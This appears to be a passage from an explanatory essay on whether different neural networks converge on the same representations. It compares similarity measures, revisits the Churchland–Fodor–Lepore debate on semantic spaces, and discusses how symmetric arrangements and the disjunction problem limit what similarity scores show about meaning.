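Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to which, but find little evidence that they converge on overall shape. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since models with the same overall shape would also have the same neighbourhoods.

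The correction affects a trend across vision and language models, so some pairs of models may still share an overall shape. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that corrects for width, and their word directions still scored 0.78 between language models from different families, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Language models trained on similar text plausibly have more in common than a language model and a vision model do.

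### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it builds a *minimum spanning tree*, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. It then counts the links that appear in both models' trees.

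This measure also rose with capability after calibration. Its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968 across the same 204 model pairs. You et al. conclude that models converge globally as well as locally, provided one compares which inputs are related rather than how far apart they are.

The tree is less global than this suggests. If no two distances are equal, it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 inputs, these links make up at least 512 of the 1,023 in the tree. We should therefore expect a strong correlation with a neighbourhood measure, and the result adds only limited evidence of agreement about the overall shape.

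They next required the distances to agree as well. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models and τ (here unrelated to Gröger and colleagues' threshold) sets how strict the comparison is. The table shows how much of the calibrated score remained, alongside the weight of a single link whose lengths differ by 10%:

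| τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree | Link with a 10% difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | under 0.1% |

The score must fall as τ shrinks, because a smaller τ penalises the same difference more. At 0.01, even a 1% difference removes almost two thirds of a link's weight, which seems too strict for comparing a picture model with a text model. The stronger evidence is that scores also rose less with capability as the test became stricter. More capable models agree better on which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree better on exact distances.

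This difference matters when carrying a single concept from one model to another, because a steering vector's length and direction depend on distances and angles. "Polite" can be closer to "formal" than to "purple" in both models even if no common rotation takes one model's direction for politeness to the other's.

### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers had a version of this debate in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a position in a space whose dimensions correspond to the activity of neurons. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked how two people could then share a concept. People have different neurons and experiences, so their spaces have different dimensions, and a position in one is not a position in the other. Matching the dimensions by what they stand for would assume the sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

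Churchland answered in 1998 that the dimensions don't have to match. Two people have similar concepts if the concepts are related to one another in similar ways within each person's space. For example, a concept of red could be the one that is near orange and far from green, no matter which neurons carry it.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell tested this idea in 2000 with small networks that learned to name colours from measurements of reflected light. They gave the networks different encodings of the same measurements and different numbers of hidden units, the units between input and output. To compare two networks, they calculated the distance between every pair of colours in each network and correlated the two lists of distances. Suppose that red and orange are 1 apart in one network, orange and blue are 4 apart, and red and blue are 5 apart. If the same distances in the other network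 are 2, 8 and 10, the correlation is perfect, even if one network has three hidden units and the other has ten.

Laakso and Cottrell found that networks with different encodings and sizes learned similar arrangements of representations, and they presented this as a rebuttal of Fodor and Lepore. Neuroscientists use much the same method to compare brains with each other and with models. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a matrix of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers don't have to match neurons across systems.

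The experiment answers part of the challenge by showing that one can measure similarity between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. But all the networks had learned the same colour names from the same samples. Training them to separate the same groups would tend to produce similar distances, as it does with image classifiers. The researchers also knew which colour each vector belonged to, so they didn't need the distances to identify which point was red.

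Fodor and Lepore replied to Churchland's proposal in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). They set aside whether anyone can define "same meaning" and asked whether "similar meaning" could replace it. They objected that geometry compares positions, which have no meaning until something else gives them one. Saying that red lies near orange helps only if one already knows which point is orange. The same problem arises for orange and for every other point in the space.

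### Perfect matches between the wrong concepts

A symmetric arrangement shows that the objection has practical consequences. Suppose that two models both place four words at the corners of the same rectangle:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| Man | (0, 0) |
| Woman | (0, 1) |
| King | (2, 0) |
| Queen | (2, 1) |

Now suppose that a researcher has the positions but not the words, and looks for the pairing that preserves all six distances. Of the 24 possible pairings, four do so:

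- Every word goes with itself.
- Man goes with woman, and king with queen.
- Man goes with king, and woman with queen.
- Man goes with queen, and woman with king.

For each pairing, a rotation or reflection (with an offset) maps one set of points exactly onto the other. CKA is 1, and every point keeps its nearest neighbours, so the correct pairing can't be identified from structure alone. A steering vector for "female" mapped using the second pairing would steer towards "male".

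A fifth word can break the symmetry. If both models place "beard" at (0, −1), it is closer to man than to woman, and only the correct pairing preserves all the distances. Exact symmetry is unlikely with thousands of words, which helps explain how vec2vec could find the right texts without paired examples. Near-symmetries could still cause errors among a few concepts, such as left and right, without changing the average score much.

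Finding a single best pairing between two models' representations doesn't show that the paired items mean the same thing. One model might arrange the twelve months evenly around a circle, and another might arrange the twelve hours of a clock in the same way. The circles can be paired perfectly in 24 ways, one for each rotation and reflection, but months and hours are still different concepts. If both circles were uneven in the same way, that could break the symmetry and leave only one perfect pairing, which would still match months with hours.

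In real experiments, researchers prevent this by giving both models the same texts, or pictures with their captions. The inputs tie the two structures to the same subject matter, which geometry alone can't do.

### What a representation is about

Even a correct pairing of inputs leaves some uncertainty about content. Landau and Keren (2026) explain this in *The Concept of Representation in ML* using Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state inside a system becomes active when the system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and always be right. A record of when the state is active fits both descriptions. So does a similarity score between two such systems, because they could match perfectly under either one.

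Landau and Keren conclude that similarity scores can't support the strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, which says that models are recovering the structure of reality itself. The evidence is also compatible with the weaker claim that large models develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but raises a different objection. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a set of events with probabilities, which isn't a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it.

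Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie a state's content to its function. On the classical version, a state represents whatever evolution selected it to indicate, which would exclude language models. They prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and a record of success can also give a state its function. If the system uses the state to fetch dogs and does badly when it fetches a horse, that failure is a reason to count its response to the horse as an error. To find out what a model's state represents, researchers would then have to study which later parts of the model use it and what that use achieves.

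This makes the causal experiments more relevant to meaning than similarity scores are. When an "elephant" direction from a language model makes Qwen3-VL report an elephant in one half of a picture, the direction matches in its effect on a task as well as in its position among other words. The months and hours would fail this test, because a direction for January would not make the other model output "January". But the disjunction problem returns at a finer level. The direction might stand for elephants or for large grey animals, and the test would give the same result either way unless the alternatives included a rhinoceros.

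The problem also affects ordinary comparisons of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about how two systems work from the similarity of their representations. This may explain some contradictory results from comparing brains with image networks. In the earlier cats-on-sofas example, a network that detects the cats and one that detects the sofas could produce the same distances. Only pictures that show cats and sofas separately would distinguish the two networks.
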